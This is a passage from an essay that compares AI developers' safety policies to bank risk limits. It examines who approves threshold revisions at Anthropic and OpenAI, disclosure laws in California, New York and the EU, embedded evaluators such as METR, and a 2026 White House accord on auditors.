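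A severe penalty for crossing a threshold can also distort the measurement. If a company would have to stop work for years after finding that a model had crossed a threshold, everyone who contributes to the finding has a reason to hope that it hasn't. At Credit Suisse, a deadline with consequences led within days to a request for a higher limit.

The argument about competitors is harder to judge. Suppose two developers have equal numbers of users, and each developer's risk rises in proportion to its users. The careful one adds a 1-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe a year, and the careless one adds 1 in 1,000. If only the careful developer pauses, withdrawing its model, and more than a tenth of its users move to the careless one, the pause increases the total risk.

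But the old commitment applied when Anthropic's own safeguards were inadequate. If a developer withdraws a model that is as dangerous as a rival's, the total risk falls unless all its users switch to the rival. The argument for carrying on therefore depends on the company being considerably safer than its rivals while failing to meet its own standard. That is possible, because an absolute standard can be very demanding, but someone outside the company should check the claim.

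Shared rules would remove much of this problem. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI has suggested that all leading developers show their safeguards are adequate before exceeding agreed limits. The proposal does not specify the first threshold or how a developer would pass the check.

### Who asked, when, and who checked

The defense explains why developers need to revise their policies, but not why they made each revision when they did or who approved it. A bank director should ask both questions about a new limit or model.

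The developers do badly when judged by who asks for a change. Anthropic's chief executive, who is also responsible for releasing models, proposes changes to the policy with the Responsible Scaling Officer, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Under the current policy, outside reviewers examine the company's Risk Reports, but their approval isn't required to change the thresholds. Anthropic publishes marked-up copies of most of its recent revisions, so outsiders can usually compare the old rule with the new one, but it did not publish one for the complete rewrite in February 2026.

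The insider exclusion has the worst timing because it relaxed a standard days before that standard first applied. The February 2026 rewrite is more defensible. Anthropic had not declared a breach, and it explained its reasons at length. It also made the change before reaching the higher levels, rather than in the week of a release, although it was getting close to those levels.

The most interesting case is Anthropic's automated research threshold, which the company revised twice. The February wording could have meant that AI had doubled researchers' productivity. In April Anthropic specified that the pace of overall progress must double, and in July it added that the threshold would not be met if AI was merely keeping a slowing trend steady. Both changes made the threshold harder to reach while models were approaching it, and Anthropic attributed them to issues that had come up in discussion.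 In November it determined that it had met the narrower threshold. This is good evidence that the revisions weren't simply a way to avoid that finding, though it doesn't prove the definition is right. If Anthropic had instead reported for years that it was still below the threshold, the changes would look like JPMorgan's new model.

### Who outside the company can see a breach

Outsiders know about most of these events because the developers told them. OpenAI voluntarily informed the US government when it delayed Astra, according to a White House official cited in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). If Anthropic confirms that it has broken its own policy in a way that creates a material safety risk, it must tell its board and "may" tell the public. Anthropic also pays for an outside review about once a year, but the review checks whether the company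 followed its procedures, not whether they made anything safer, a limitation shared by many banks' internal audits.

#### Disclosure laws

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers that materially change their published safety frameworks to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. They must generally report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and they may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether they are following their frameworks. Crossing a capability threshold isn't in itself a reportable incident. New York has a similar law, the RAISE Act. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents, evaluate the most advanced models itself and fine their developers.

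The laws may not protect the policies that outsiders care about most. OpenAI wrote a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it meets the Californian and European rules, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework can define catastrophic risk differently. Anthropic also has a separate compliance document. A developer might therefore loosen its voluntary policy without changing its compliance document, and a regulator would have a weaker case for objecting.

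#### Evaluators inside the companies

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from METR would have access similar to its employees'. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to their reports but can't veto them. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

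This is an improvement, because someone inside the company can notice that a threshold has been crossed even if the company hasn't announced it. A delay in reporting could still matter a great deal. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after its first warning about the model, so a report held back for a month would have come out after the release.

Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners whom supervisors station inside large banks. But a bank supervisor can demand records by law and order the bank to hold more capital, restrict its dividends or stop an unsafe practice. METR's staff need permission to work inside AI companies, and they can only report what they find.

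#### Auditors under the White House accord

The next change comes from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

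The auditors will therefore arrive a month before the standards they are supposed to apply. If those standards require only that a company have a policy and a safety team, nearly all of these developers would pass today, just as Lehman would have passed for having a risk limit. A more useful standard would require the auditor to establish when staff first suspected that a model had crossed a threshold, and what work on the model continued before the company announced anything.
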